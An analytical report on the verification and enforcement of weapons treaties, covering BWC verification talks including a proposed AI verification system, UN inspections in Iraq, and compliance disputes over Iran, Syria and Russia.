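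Progress has been faster since then. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports clear consensus at the February 2026 session that the 2027 review conference should set up a further group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted the group to cover only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction, while others wanted it to cover the whole treaty, including the promise of peaceful cooperation in Article X.

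Delegations also disagreed over the draft's phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which diplomats had chosen in 2022 to leave open whether the measures would be binding. Some replied that verification does not work without legal force. Others thought that a legally binding core could have voluntary measures around it. The second view has some merit because voluntary visits could begin years before a new treaty entered into force, but a state with something to hide could decline every visit.

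The ninth session met in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026 and began badly. Delegates refused in the formal meeting to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer, who now chairs the group, told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. The mood improved after he moved the work into small groups. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports measurable progress, especially on the science body, but describes export restrictions as deeply contested.

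By the end of the week, the delegates had settled almost all of the passages on what a verification group should discuss, and the whole section on confidence-building. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports the support unit's calculation that 93.5% of the draft had formal or informal agreement. This figure overstates how close the delegates are to success, because they accept each passage on the assumption that they will accept the whole, and if the whole fails, nobody is bound by any of it. The remaining disputes include sanctions, the powers of the annual meeting and whether every later decision must be unanimous. A single delegation could hold up the rest over any of these.

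The tenth and last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting of the parties for 14 to 16 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether another forum would work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol, which would suit investigations of alleged use but not inspections of laboratories.

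Even complete success in December would not lead directly to inspections, because the group can only make recommendations to the 2027 review conference. If that conference agrees, the new verification group would meet for 20 days a year, and the next review conference, in 2032, might then start negotiations. According to CBW Events, participants in the December 2025 session pointed out that a new organisation would be at least a decade away even if governments began negotiating a treaty at once.

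The politics have partly reversed since 2001. In November 2025 China called for a binding protocol with effective verification, and Kazakhstan wants an international agency for biological security. Russia and Iran have long demanded a binding instrument, but they have held up the current talks most often. Iran's objections tend to be about substance, such as whether all seven topics get equal treatment. Russia's have mostly been about procedure, and outside observers cannot easily tell whether it wants a better text or no text at all.

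### An AI system that everyone can trust

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump promised an international effort to enforce the BWC, built around "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised many people in Geneva, because no American government had seemed so open to verification since 2001.

Some commentators saw the speech as an opportunity, while others noted how little detail there was. NTI, a Washington think tank, welcomed a head of state's attention to the issue and said it had long favoured such uses of technology. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised governments to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* observes that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject, and that neither the White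 House nor the State Department published an outline.

American officials have since held two events for diplomats. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, attended the first, in December 2025, which left much unresolved. According to the programme published by UNODA, the second, held with Germany on 19 August 2026, separated practical uses available soon from those that must wait until "AI models are more mature" and the necessary data exists. This was more cautious than the speech.

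In the near term, software could plausibly help a ministry with few staff compile its declaration, translate other countries' declarations, or identify laboratories that appear in scientific papers but not in their governments' declarations. Human analysts could then check the mismatches.

Using AI to judge compliance is much harder. Developers would have only a handful of confirmed weapons programmes to train a system on, and most of those are decades old. If the system scanned 10,000 sites, even a false alarm rate that would be excellent in most applications would produce far more false alarms than real cases, as it would for human inspectors. CBW Events raises two further doubts. A shared system might leak secrets if governments trained it on classified information, and states may not trust a verdict when nobody can see how the system reached it. An accused government would certainly object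 on those grounds.

The AI system would also need information to analyse. In August 2026 the American delegation was still questioning the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. If governments have no duty to supply information or admit visitors, the system would have to rely on public sources, any intelligence that agencies will share, and the existing declarations, which 72 parties had not submitted by 9 December 2025.

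## What did Iraq show about inspections?

In 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq also had to supply information and admit international inspectors, who worked there for more than seven years. No other country has had to open all three kinds of programme to inspectors with such wide powers. Iraq is therefore the best evidence of how much inspectors can achieve when a government has no legal right to refuse them.

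### A bomb programme beside an inspected site

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969, and the IAEA inspected it twice a year. Thorne, one of the agency's chief inspectors, wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the visits covered two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at Tuwaitha, a large research centre near Baghdad. These took up little more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors found the reactor fuel where Iraq said it was, but they had no routine access to the other buildings.

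Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981. In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Pauly (2025) argues that the raid led Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, to spend more on the nuclear programme and hide it better. His scientists avoided foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. Electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight, made the most progress. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it for cheaper ones, so many foreign experts thought it obsolete. Iraq first separated uranium this way in January 1986.

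After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to build a bomb within six months. It planned to use the highly enriched uranium in the reactor fuel that the IAEA was safeguarding. Inspectors came only twice a year, so the gap between their visits was about as long as Iraq's schedule for building the bomb. The coalition's bombing in January 1991 ended the attempt.

The inspectors missed the rest of the programme partly because of how the IAEA understood its rules. It evaluated each declared facility separately and did not ask whether a country's activities made sense as a whole. Officials also commonly believed that they had legal authority only over the material a state had declared. *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, an article published by the Arms Control Association, calls this belief "ill-founded" because comprehensive agreements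 cover all the nuclear material in a country.

Lack of information mattered as much as the rules. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection, but it had only press speculation and did not know which building to ask for. A bolder reading of the rules would have helped only if someone had also told the agency where to look. Governments kept what little they knew to themselves. American officials were surprised by the size of the programme after the war, and Israeli intelligence began to hear of the secret enrichment work only in 1989, according to Pauly.

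### What Resolution 687 allowed

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April, gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km, and any material or equipment for nuclear weapons. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the chemical, biological and missile work, and the IAEA handled the nuclear programme with UNSCOM's help.

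| | IAEA safeguards in Iraq before 1991 | Inspections under Resolution 687 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An agreement between Iraq and the IAEA | A Security Council order that Iraq accepted after losing a war |
| Where inspectors could go | Agreed points at declared sites | Any site that UNSCOM chose |
| What happened to weapons material | Inspectors checked it and left it with Iraq | Inspectors removed it, destroyed it or made it harmless |
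| Help from foreign intelligence | Almost none | Photographs, tips and weapons experts |
| Penalty for refusing | A report to the IAEA's board and possibly to the Council | A continuing ban on Iraqi exports, and the threat of force |

The export ban was the strongest pressure on Iraq, which depended on selling oil. The ban would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every step of disarmament, so any permanent member could keep it in place with a veto. The resolution set no date or intermediate stage for partial relief.

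Using intelligence from governments also had a drawback. Iraqi officials said from the start that spies would come in with the inspectors. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US agencies had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for their own purposes. Iraq had other strong reasons to obstruct inspectors, but the reports gave it a better excuse.

### Magnets, shells and missiles

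The first IAEA team, 35 people, arrived in May 1991 and soon located most of the declared reactor fuel. Iraqi staff had moved some of it during the bombing and buried it in pits in farmland, and they willingly showed the inspectors where. They were less helpful about the rest of the programme. Thorne reports that workers had stripped suspect buildings and wrecked some further after the air raids. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for one.

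Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American wartime programme studied pictures of Tarmiya, and analysts realised that the discs were magnets for electromagnetic separation. The next team tracked the magnets to a military camp, where guards kept the inspectors out for three days while the equipment disappeared. The team arrived unannounced at a second camp. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two colleagues drove after the convoy and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

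On 7 July Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. By the IAEA's measure that is about 40 significant quantities, though turning it into bomb material would have taken years of enrichment. In September inspectors in a Baghdad office found a progress report on bomb design. When they refused to give the papers back, Iraqi officials held them in the car park for several days.

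UNSCOM (1998) published totals for the weapons it had destroyed, and the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, compiled figures that also cover the IAEA's work.

| Programme | Destroyed under supervision |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16 buildings used for weapons work, and the enrichment equipment that inspectors recovered |
| Chemical | 38,537 filled and empty munitions, 690 tonnes of agent, more than 3,000 tonnes of precursors |
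| Biological | The whole Al-Hakam production plant and 17,750 kg of growth medium |
| Missiles | 48 operational long-range missiles and 30 chemical warheads |

The IAEA also had all the highly enriched uranium flown out of the country by early 1994. These totals were incomplete, however, because Iraq had secretly destroyed many other weapons in the summer of 1991 and did not tell UNSCOM until March 1992. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq had at first declared 48 operational missiles and hidden 85.

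Iraqi officials later said they had feared an attack if they admitted to having still more weapons. But they had blown up, burned or melted the evidence that could have cleared them. Iraq said it had destroyed 29,662 chemical munitions on its own, of which 854 were filled. According to a balance sheet reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, UNSCOM accepted that about 13,660 had been destroyed. It could not confirm what had happened to about 15,900 empty munitions that Iraq said it had melted down, or to about 100 that Iraq said had contained biological agents.

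Most of the missing items were therefore empty shells and bombs, which pose little danger without agent to put in them. The hundred biological munitions mattered much more. UNSCOM's inspectors also concluded that even a handful of missiles filled with dried anthrax or nerve agent would threaten Iraq's neighbours, and they could never rule out a hidden stock that small.

### How growth medium exposed the biological programme

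Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. Inspectors repeatedly visited Al-Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal feed plant but which turned out to be its main factory for biological agents. An internal UNSCOM report in 1994 concluded that the site could not be used to produce biological weapons, which infuriated some of the inspectors who had been there, according to CBW Events.

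UNSCOM made its case with trade records. In the late 1980s foreign companies had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to culture bacteria. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year, and by 1995 about 17 tonnes were missing. Growth medium doesn't multiply as microbes do, so the inspectors could account for it much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. This worked because Iraq had bought so much from suppliers who kept records. A much smaller programme would have been harder to detect this way.

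Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the tapes in 2003. Pauly quotes from a discussion in May 1995 about whether to admit the biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it because France and Russia, which favoured easing sanctions, could not defend such an obvious gap in Iraq's account. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industries, opposed a full admission. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July that it had produced large amounts of biological agents but denied ever putting them into weapons.

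Kamel fled to Jordan on 7 August after a family feud and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. He told them that Iraq had filled missile warheads with biological agents, and described the crash effort to build a nuclear bomb. Officials in Baghdad did not know how much he would reveal. They packed microfiches, computer disks and photographs into boxes and locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's farm. On 18 August a security officer hinted that the inspectors should look there, which let Iraq blame Kamel for hiding everything.

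Inspectors had extracted Iraq's admission of biological production a month before Kamel left, but they had not established that Iraq had filled weapons, nor had they uncovered the crash programme. Dick Cheney, the American vice president, later cited Kamel's defection as a reminder that defectors often reveal more than inspectors do, which undersells the inspectors. Kamel also told the UN that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but officials who cited his defection as proof of Iraqi deceit seldom mentioned this. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al-Hakam in 1996.

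### The cheater's dilemma

After 1991 Iraq kept behaving as if it had weapons to hide. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) uses Iraqi records to argue that the leadership was stuck, because revealing more about past weapons and continuing to deny them both made the lifting of sanctions less likely.

Iraq's 1991 decision to hide parts of its weapons programmes made later disclosure harder. In a 2023 lecture, Braut-Hegghammer described how Iraqi weapons scientists recommended full disclosure that spring because they thought programmes with thousands of employees could not stay secret. Kamel overruled them and decided to declare only what foreigners already knew. After that, each true admission also exposed an earlier lie. In 1995 Kamel argued against admitting to the biological programme, partly because Iraq had hidden it inside its chemical declarations and a confession would force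 inspectors to reopen those too.

The CIA judged in October 1991 that Iraq was concealing things mainly to keep its options open. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this was a sensible reading at the time, but finds that American officials never seriously reconsidered it. They had reason to in 1992, when UN inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq no longer threatened the region with these weapons and that most of the remaining work was accounting.

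Saddam also had trouble getting his own officials to cooperate. He ordered full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1995, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement. Some staff ignored such orders, even when ministers spent hours pleading with them. Others hid documents and centrifuge designs at home, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. An inspector who dug up a blueprint in a scientist's garden would have suspected the government, but some of these scientists had acted alone.

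Pauly thinks this account blames Iraqi disorganisation too much and the United States too little. Sanctions could persuade Iraq to disarm only if disarming would end them, and Iraqi leaders came to believe that it wouldn't. Saddam complained to his advisers as early as August 1991 that the Americans had given nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread". In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said publicly that the United States did not agree with countries that wanted sanctions lifted once Iraq met its weapons obligations.

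Pauly's explanation fits well with the years after 1996, when Washington more or less confirmed Iraq's suspicion. It is less convincing for 1991. Saddam claimed in the August meeting to have given up everything, including his biological weapons, but Iraq did not admit producing any biological agents until four years later, and the United States could hardly have rewarded disarmament it had no way of seeing.

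UN inspectors in 1992 and American investigators after 2003 raised another possibility, that Saddam was bluffing to make Iran think he still had weapons. Pauly finds no new evidence for this in the Iraqi records. Fear of Iran may have made Iraq less willing to publish the details of its weakness, but a government that wanted to be feared would not have denied having the weapons so often.

### From the 1998 breakdown to the war

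After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate Iraq's concealment, which meant asking to enter military sites and Saddam's palaces. Saddam told his advisers that he could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq announced on 5 August 1998 that it would stop cooperating, and in October the US Congress made overthrowing Saddam's government official policy. The inspectors left on 16 December, and American and British aircraft began four days of bombing that night.

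By then, the IAEA had nearly completed its work and UNSCOM had not. The IAEA concluded in October 1997 that nothing indicated Iraq had ever produced a nuclear weapon (Dillon 2002, *L'AIEA en Iraq*). The agency reported in January 2003 that it had dismantled the nuclear programme before it left Iraq (report reproduced by the Acronym Institute). UNSCOM still had "serious doubts" that Iraq had destroyed its biological programme in 1991, according to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, and could not verify the destruction of seven Iraqi-built missiles. UNSCOM's failure to settle the biological question had a lasting effect, because opponents of inspections under the BWC could point out that it had powers no treaty would ever match.

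During the gap that followed, the IAEA resumed routine NPT inspections, sending a team to Tuwaitha each January from 2000 to 2002, and the Iraqis cooperated (IAEA, 2002). The teams only verified stocks of low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium that were already under seal, so a good result was almost no evidence of whether Iraq had restarted weapons work elsewhere.

Intelligence agencies were a poor substitute for inspectors. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, published by the CIA in October 2002, claimed that most parts of Iraq's biological programme were "larger and more advanced than they were before the Gulf war". One of the main sources for such claims was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story of mobile biological laboratories. Few governments doubted that Iraq had some banned weapons or programmes. They disagreed mainly about how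 much this mattered and what to do about it.

In November 2002 the Security Council ordered Iraq to accept new inspections and submit another declaration. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, led UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Its inspectors started work on 27 November and had much better access than UNSCOM's.

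UNMOVIC's inspectors inherited unresolved questions about Iraq's old weapons. In January 2003 Blix told the Council that some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent remained unaccounted for, according to Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*. Iraq could not show convincingly that it had destroyed the 8,500 litres of anthrax it admitted making, and it had failed to declare growth medium that could have made about 5,000 litres more. UNMOVIC listed about 100 unresolved issues in 29 clusters. Blix warned the Council in February against assuming that unaccounted-for weapons existed, but gaps in the accounts were easy to mistake for hidden weapons.

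The inspectors' failure to find weapons also changed few minds. Suppose an official is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, and thinks inspectors would miss them half the time because Iraq hides things well. If the inspectors find nothing, the official should still be 82% sure (0.9 × 0.5, divided by 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1). If the official thought inspectors would miss the weapons only 5% of the time, the figure would fall to 31%. But after Iraq's record of deceit in the 1990s, hardly anyone in Washington trusted inspectors that much.

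The IAEA had an easier case to make, because a revived nuclear programme would have needed large equipment and rare material. On 7 March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, presented *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* to the Council. He reported no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and said that documents about an alleged uranium purchase from Niger were fake. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

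The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team with more than a thousand staff, then searched the country without any government to obstruct it. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Soldiers found thousands of old chemical shells and bombs over the following years, but these dated from before 1991 and were mostly corroded. The UN's inspectors had therefore been much more effective than they got credit for, although they could not have proved it themselves.

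It is disputed whether a more convincing inspection report could have prevented the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration chiefly feared Iraqi weapons and their possible links to terrorists. The other holds that it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, no inspector's finding would have made much difference.

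### Programme 93+2

The IAEA began to reform its inspections in 1993, long before the invasion, in response to what it had missed in Iraq before 1991. North Korea's false declaration in 1992 added to the pressure. Van Moyland (1996), in *The IAEA's Safeguards Programme '93+2'*, describes fears that such cases would damage the credibility of the NPT, whose extension was due to be decided in 1995. The agency planned to finish the reform in two years, which is why it was called '93+2'.

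The IAEA split the programme into two parts. The first used powers it already had, such as taking swabs for traces of nuclear material at places inspectors could already enter. The second needed new consent from each state and became the Additional Protocol. Much of what the protocol requires states to declare is the kind of thing Iraq had kept from inspectors, including most of the buildings at Tuwaitha and the factories that made its enrichment equipment.

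Governments did not give the protocol the powers of Resolution 687. Inspectors under the protocol cannot seize material or search wherever they like, and a state that keeps them out does not automatically lose its export income. Industrial countries with nothing to hide would never have accepted the terms imposed on Iraq. The protocol is also voluntary, so a government like Saddam's could have refused to sign it, leaving the IAEA with little more than its old powers and a reason to be suspicious. Iraq brought the protocol into force in 2012, under a new government.

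## What happens to a state that breaks the rules?

None of the three treaties automatically penalizes a state that breaks it. Each sets out steps for raising a complaint, and somebody then has to decide whether and how to punish the violator. The Security Council could dictate terms to Iraq in 1991 because Iraq had just lost a war, but other governments accused of breaking the treaties have usually been in a stronger position.

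### Three procedures

The NPT has no penalty clause, so enforcement relies on the IAEA's statute. As Fisher (2023) explains, the IAEA's Director General must report a breach of safeguards to the agency's 35-state board. The board votes on whether the state is in non-compliance, and no member has a veto. If it finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the other IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the board can take these steps together or one at a time, so months of diplomacy can pass between a finding and a report to the UN.

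The board's own penalties are mild. It can stop technical help, ask for the return of equipment and suspend a state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can order every UN member to cut off trade, or authorise force. Either step takes nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

The CWC gives its parties more power to act themselves. The OPCW's Executive Council can set a deadline for a state to correct a violation. If the state misses it, the conference of all the parties can suspend some of the state's rights and recommend joint measures against it. The conference decides by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and no country has a veto. The conference can also take a grave case to the Security Council, which is again the only body that can make sanctions binding on all states.

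Under Article V of the BWC, the parties promise to consult each other about any problem, and any party can call a meeting of all parties to discuss one. Article VI lets a party complain to the Security Council, with evidence, and obliges parties to cooperate if the Council investigates. No organization is responsible for determining whether a party has broken the treaty before a complaint goes to the Council. Under an arrangement dating from 1987, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged biological or chemical attack, but not secret production. In practice, the experts need the consent of the country concerned.

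### Iran's first referral

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then learned that Iran had been hiding nuclear work for about 18 years and had tested centrifuges with uranium it had never declared. Britain, France and Germany asked for time to negotiate, and Iran suspended enrichment while they talked. It restarted part of the suspended work in August 2005. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance that September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, three and a half years after Natanz became public.

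The Council moved quickly by its own standards. In July 2006 it ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. It imposed sanctions on nuclear and missile trade that December and tightened them in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Russia and China voted for every round, after weakening the drafts. Iran kept building centrifuges anyway, going from a few hundred at Natanz at the end of 2006 to about 19,000 across the country by 2013.

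In 2012 the United States and the European Union went well beyond the Council's sanctions by targeting Iran's banks and oil, and Iran's oil exports roughly halved. Iran accepted temporary limits in late 2013 and a full agreement in July 2015. American officials have tended to credit the sanctions. But the talks also progressed after Washington dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment entirely, which Iran had rejected throughout. Probably neither the sanctions nor the concession would have been enough alone.

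Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67%, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. The Security Council resolution, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), asked the IAEA to report when its inspections showed that Iran had taken the agreed steps. That report would end the earlier sanctions, which was a more definite offer than Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had ever received.

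The negotiators expected that Russia or China might later veto renewed sanctions on Iran, so they created a process, which diplomats call "snapback", that a veto could not block. Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran had seriously broken it. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member could veto that vote.

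President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began to exceed them, reaching 60% enrichment in 2021. A state that complies and loses the reward anyway has less reason to comply next time. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, nearly all the other Council members replied that it had given up that right by leaving.

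### From a finding to a war

From 2019, IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared, and Iran's explanations did not satisfy them. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over those sites. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 members abstained, according to DW, which also reported Iran's reply that it would open another enrichment site. The board also found that the Director General could not confirm that the programme was peaceful and that this raised questions for the Security Council (UK government, 2025), but it put off formally reporting Iran to the Council.

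Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA suspended its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff at the end of the month for their safety. Iran then had 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained a little over ten significant quantities of uranium-235.

The strikes probably wrecked thousands of centrifuges that had kept running despite two decades of resolutions, and supporters can cite this in their defence. But the strikes also ended the inspections through which the rest of the world knew where the uranium was. The Security Council had not authorised the strikes.

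Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. Snapback took effect later that month. The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, stop arms deals and penalise missile development, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). In November the IAEA's board demanded details of the uranium stockpile, and Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

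A second war began on 28 February 2026 and again damaged nuclear sites. In June the IAEA (2026) board regretted that Iran had failed to remedy its non-compliance "over the past 12 months". On 9 September it reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. This was 15 months after finding Iran non-compliant, compared with less than five months in 2005–2006. By then UN sanctions had been back in force for almost a year, so the referral added no obvious new penalty.

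Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the panel of experts meant to monitor those sanctions. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the two had already rejected eight candidates for the panel, and that the Council's Iran sanctions committee had no chair and could not work. Russia and China say that snapback was invalid and that the sanctions lapsed permanently in October 2025. Britain's ambassador insisted that the sanctions bind every UN member. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States now wants a monitoring panel outside the Council, like the one eleven governments set up for North Korea after a Russian veto.

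The Council did discuss the referral on 27 October, but the meeting produced no new measures. Russia and China voted against holding it, but the veto does not apply to procedural votes, and the proposal passed 11 to 2, the Iranian newspaper Kayhan (2026) reported. At the meeting, Iran's ambassador complained of the Council's "silence" about the attacks on his country.

Iran's envoy in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA's board in November that the agency had lost track of the uranium because of the bombing, and was blaming the victim. He contrasted the board's response with the one after Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq, when IAEA member states passed nearly ten resolutions (Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). Grossi has told the board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, but the board has not condemned the attacks on Iran.

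That complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't explain Iran's conduct well. The June 2025 finding concerned failures that began in 2019. Iran says that it cannot give inspectors safe access to bombed buildings, which may be true, but it could still send a written account of what it has and where. According to Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site that translated Grossi's November report, Iran has given the IAEA no information about its declared material and facilities, apart from the Bushehr power station. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief added the condition that the IAEA must first condemn the strikes (JNS's *Iran*).

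In his report, Grossi does not accuse Iran of making a weapon, but the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors know less about Iran's uranium now than they did at the first referral twenty years ago. Grossi suggested gradual steps towards their return.

### Syria's seven years

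Syria joined the CWC in September 2013 to avoid an American attack. On 21 August, rockets filled with sarin had hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, killing several hundred people by the lowest estimates and more than 1,400 by the highest. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia proposed that Syria hand over its arsenal instead. Russia and the United States agreed on a plan, and the Security Council unanimously endorsed it, warning that it would impose measures if Syria broke the terms. By June 2014 Syria had shipped out the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The threat of force and the joint plan that followed produced the quickest result in any of these cases.

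Syrian forces were dropping chlorine on towns before the last shipment left. In 2015 the Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was responsible for the chemical attacks. The team blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks. The Council had threatened penalties for using chemical weapons, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That April, a sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun killed more than 80 people. The team blamed Syrian forces for that attack too, and in November Russia vetoed the team's renewal.

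The parties to the CWC then acted without the UN Security Council. At a special session in June 2018 they voted to let the OPCW identify perpetrators, and in April 2020 its new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it was hiding. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021 the parties suspended its right to vote and to hold office in the OPCW, which they had never done to any member before. This was seven years after the first chlorine attack that investigators attributed to Syria.

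The suspension had little visible effect, and Syria still left its declaration incomplete. OPCW investigators have not attributed any chemical attack after 2018 to Syrian forces, but the suspension came three years too late to explain that. American, British and French air strikes in April 2018 may have helped stop the attacks. The government was also winning the war by then and had less use for the gas.

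Inspectors got the cooperation they wanted after the Assad government fell in December 2024. Syria's emergencies minister told the OPCW's conference in November 2026 that the new authorities had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened sites that inspectors had never been able to enter. Asharq Al-Awsat's report on his speech adds that inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared weapons in May. The 42 bombs destroyed in August were the first weapons whose destruction the OPCW had verified in Syria since 2014.

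A change of government in Damascus did more for Syria's compliance than any finding or vote, and the penalty then had to be lifted. Forty-four states, including Syria, sponsored a proposal to reinstate its rights, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), and the conference left the final decision to the Executive Council. The council restored the rights by consensus in July 2026, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026).

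### Russia and the limits of the OPCW

Syria had the protection of a permanent member of the Security Council, and Russia is itself a permanent member. After Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in March 2018, more than 20 countries expelled over 100 Russian officials within the month, and the United States imposed sanctions that August. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, a Novichok, but did not say who had used it. Russia denied involvement. In August 2020 Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia, and laboratories in several countries found another Novichok in his samples.

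The CWC lets states formally question another state about its compliance without requesting an inspection. In October 2021, 45 states put such questions to Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. Russia had ten days to answer and replied in time, largely with questions of its own.

The use of chemicals in Ukraine has been much more frequent. By November 2025 Ukraine had reported over 11,000 Russian uses of toxic chemicals since 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025). Outsiders have not verified most of these reports, although the OPCW's findings of CS support some of them. The Dutch and German security services have concluded that Russia is escalating its use of chemicals, which Russia denies. Ukraine published its own investigation in November 2026, and according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero,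 the OPCW's staff confirmed that its methods met their standards. The OPCW has not yet named those responsible.

Russia has lost the seat it had always held on the OPCW's Executive Council. In 2023 it sought re-election and got 65 votes when it needed 66. It failed again in 2024 and in 2025, when its total fell to 51 (TASS's *Russia says OPCW executive council election not above board* (2026)). Voters may have been punishing the invasion of Ukraine as much as any use of chemicals. Losing the seat has not led Russia to admit using chemicals, and Ukraine continues to report attacks.

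### Two complaints under the biological treaty

Only two governments have called a formal meeting under Article V of the BWC to accuse another party. Cuba did so in 1997, alleging that an American crop-spraying aircraft had released *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys vegetables, while crossing the island in October 1996. Farmers in Matanzas province found the insect that December. The United States answered that the pilot had released only smoke, to make himself visible to a nearby Cuban airliner.

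The parties met in Geneva in August 1997, ten months after the flight, under a British chairman. A dozen governments sent technical comments, and in December the chairman's group reported that it could not reach a definitive conclusion because of the complexity of the subject and the passage of time. The insect was already present elsewhere in the Caribbean, so it could have reached Cuba without a deliberate release. Settling the case probably required entomologists in Cuban fields within weeks, and the BWC had none to send.

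Russia made the other complaint in June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. It alleged that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work. Ukraine and the United States said the laboratories studied ordinary diseases under a programme, begun after the Soviet collapse, to secure dangerous germs and detect outbreaks. The parties met in Geneva that August and September. Most of the governments that took a position rejected the allegation, but the meeting made decisions by consensus, so its report simply recorded that the parties had not agreed.

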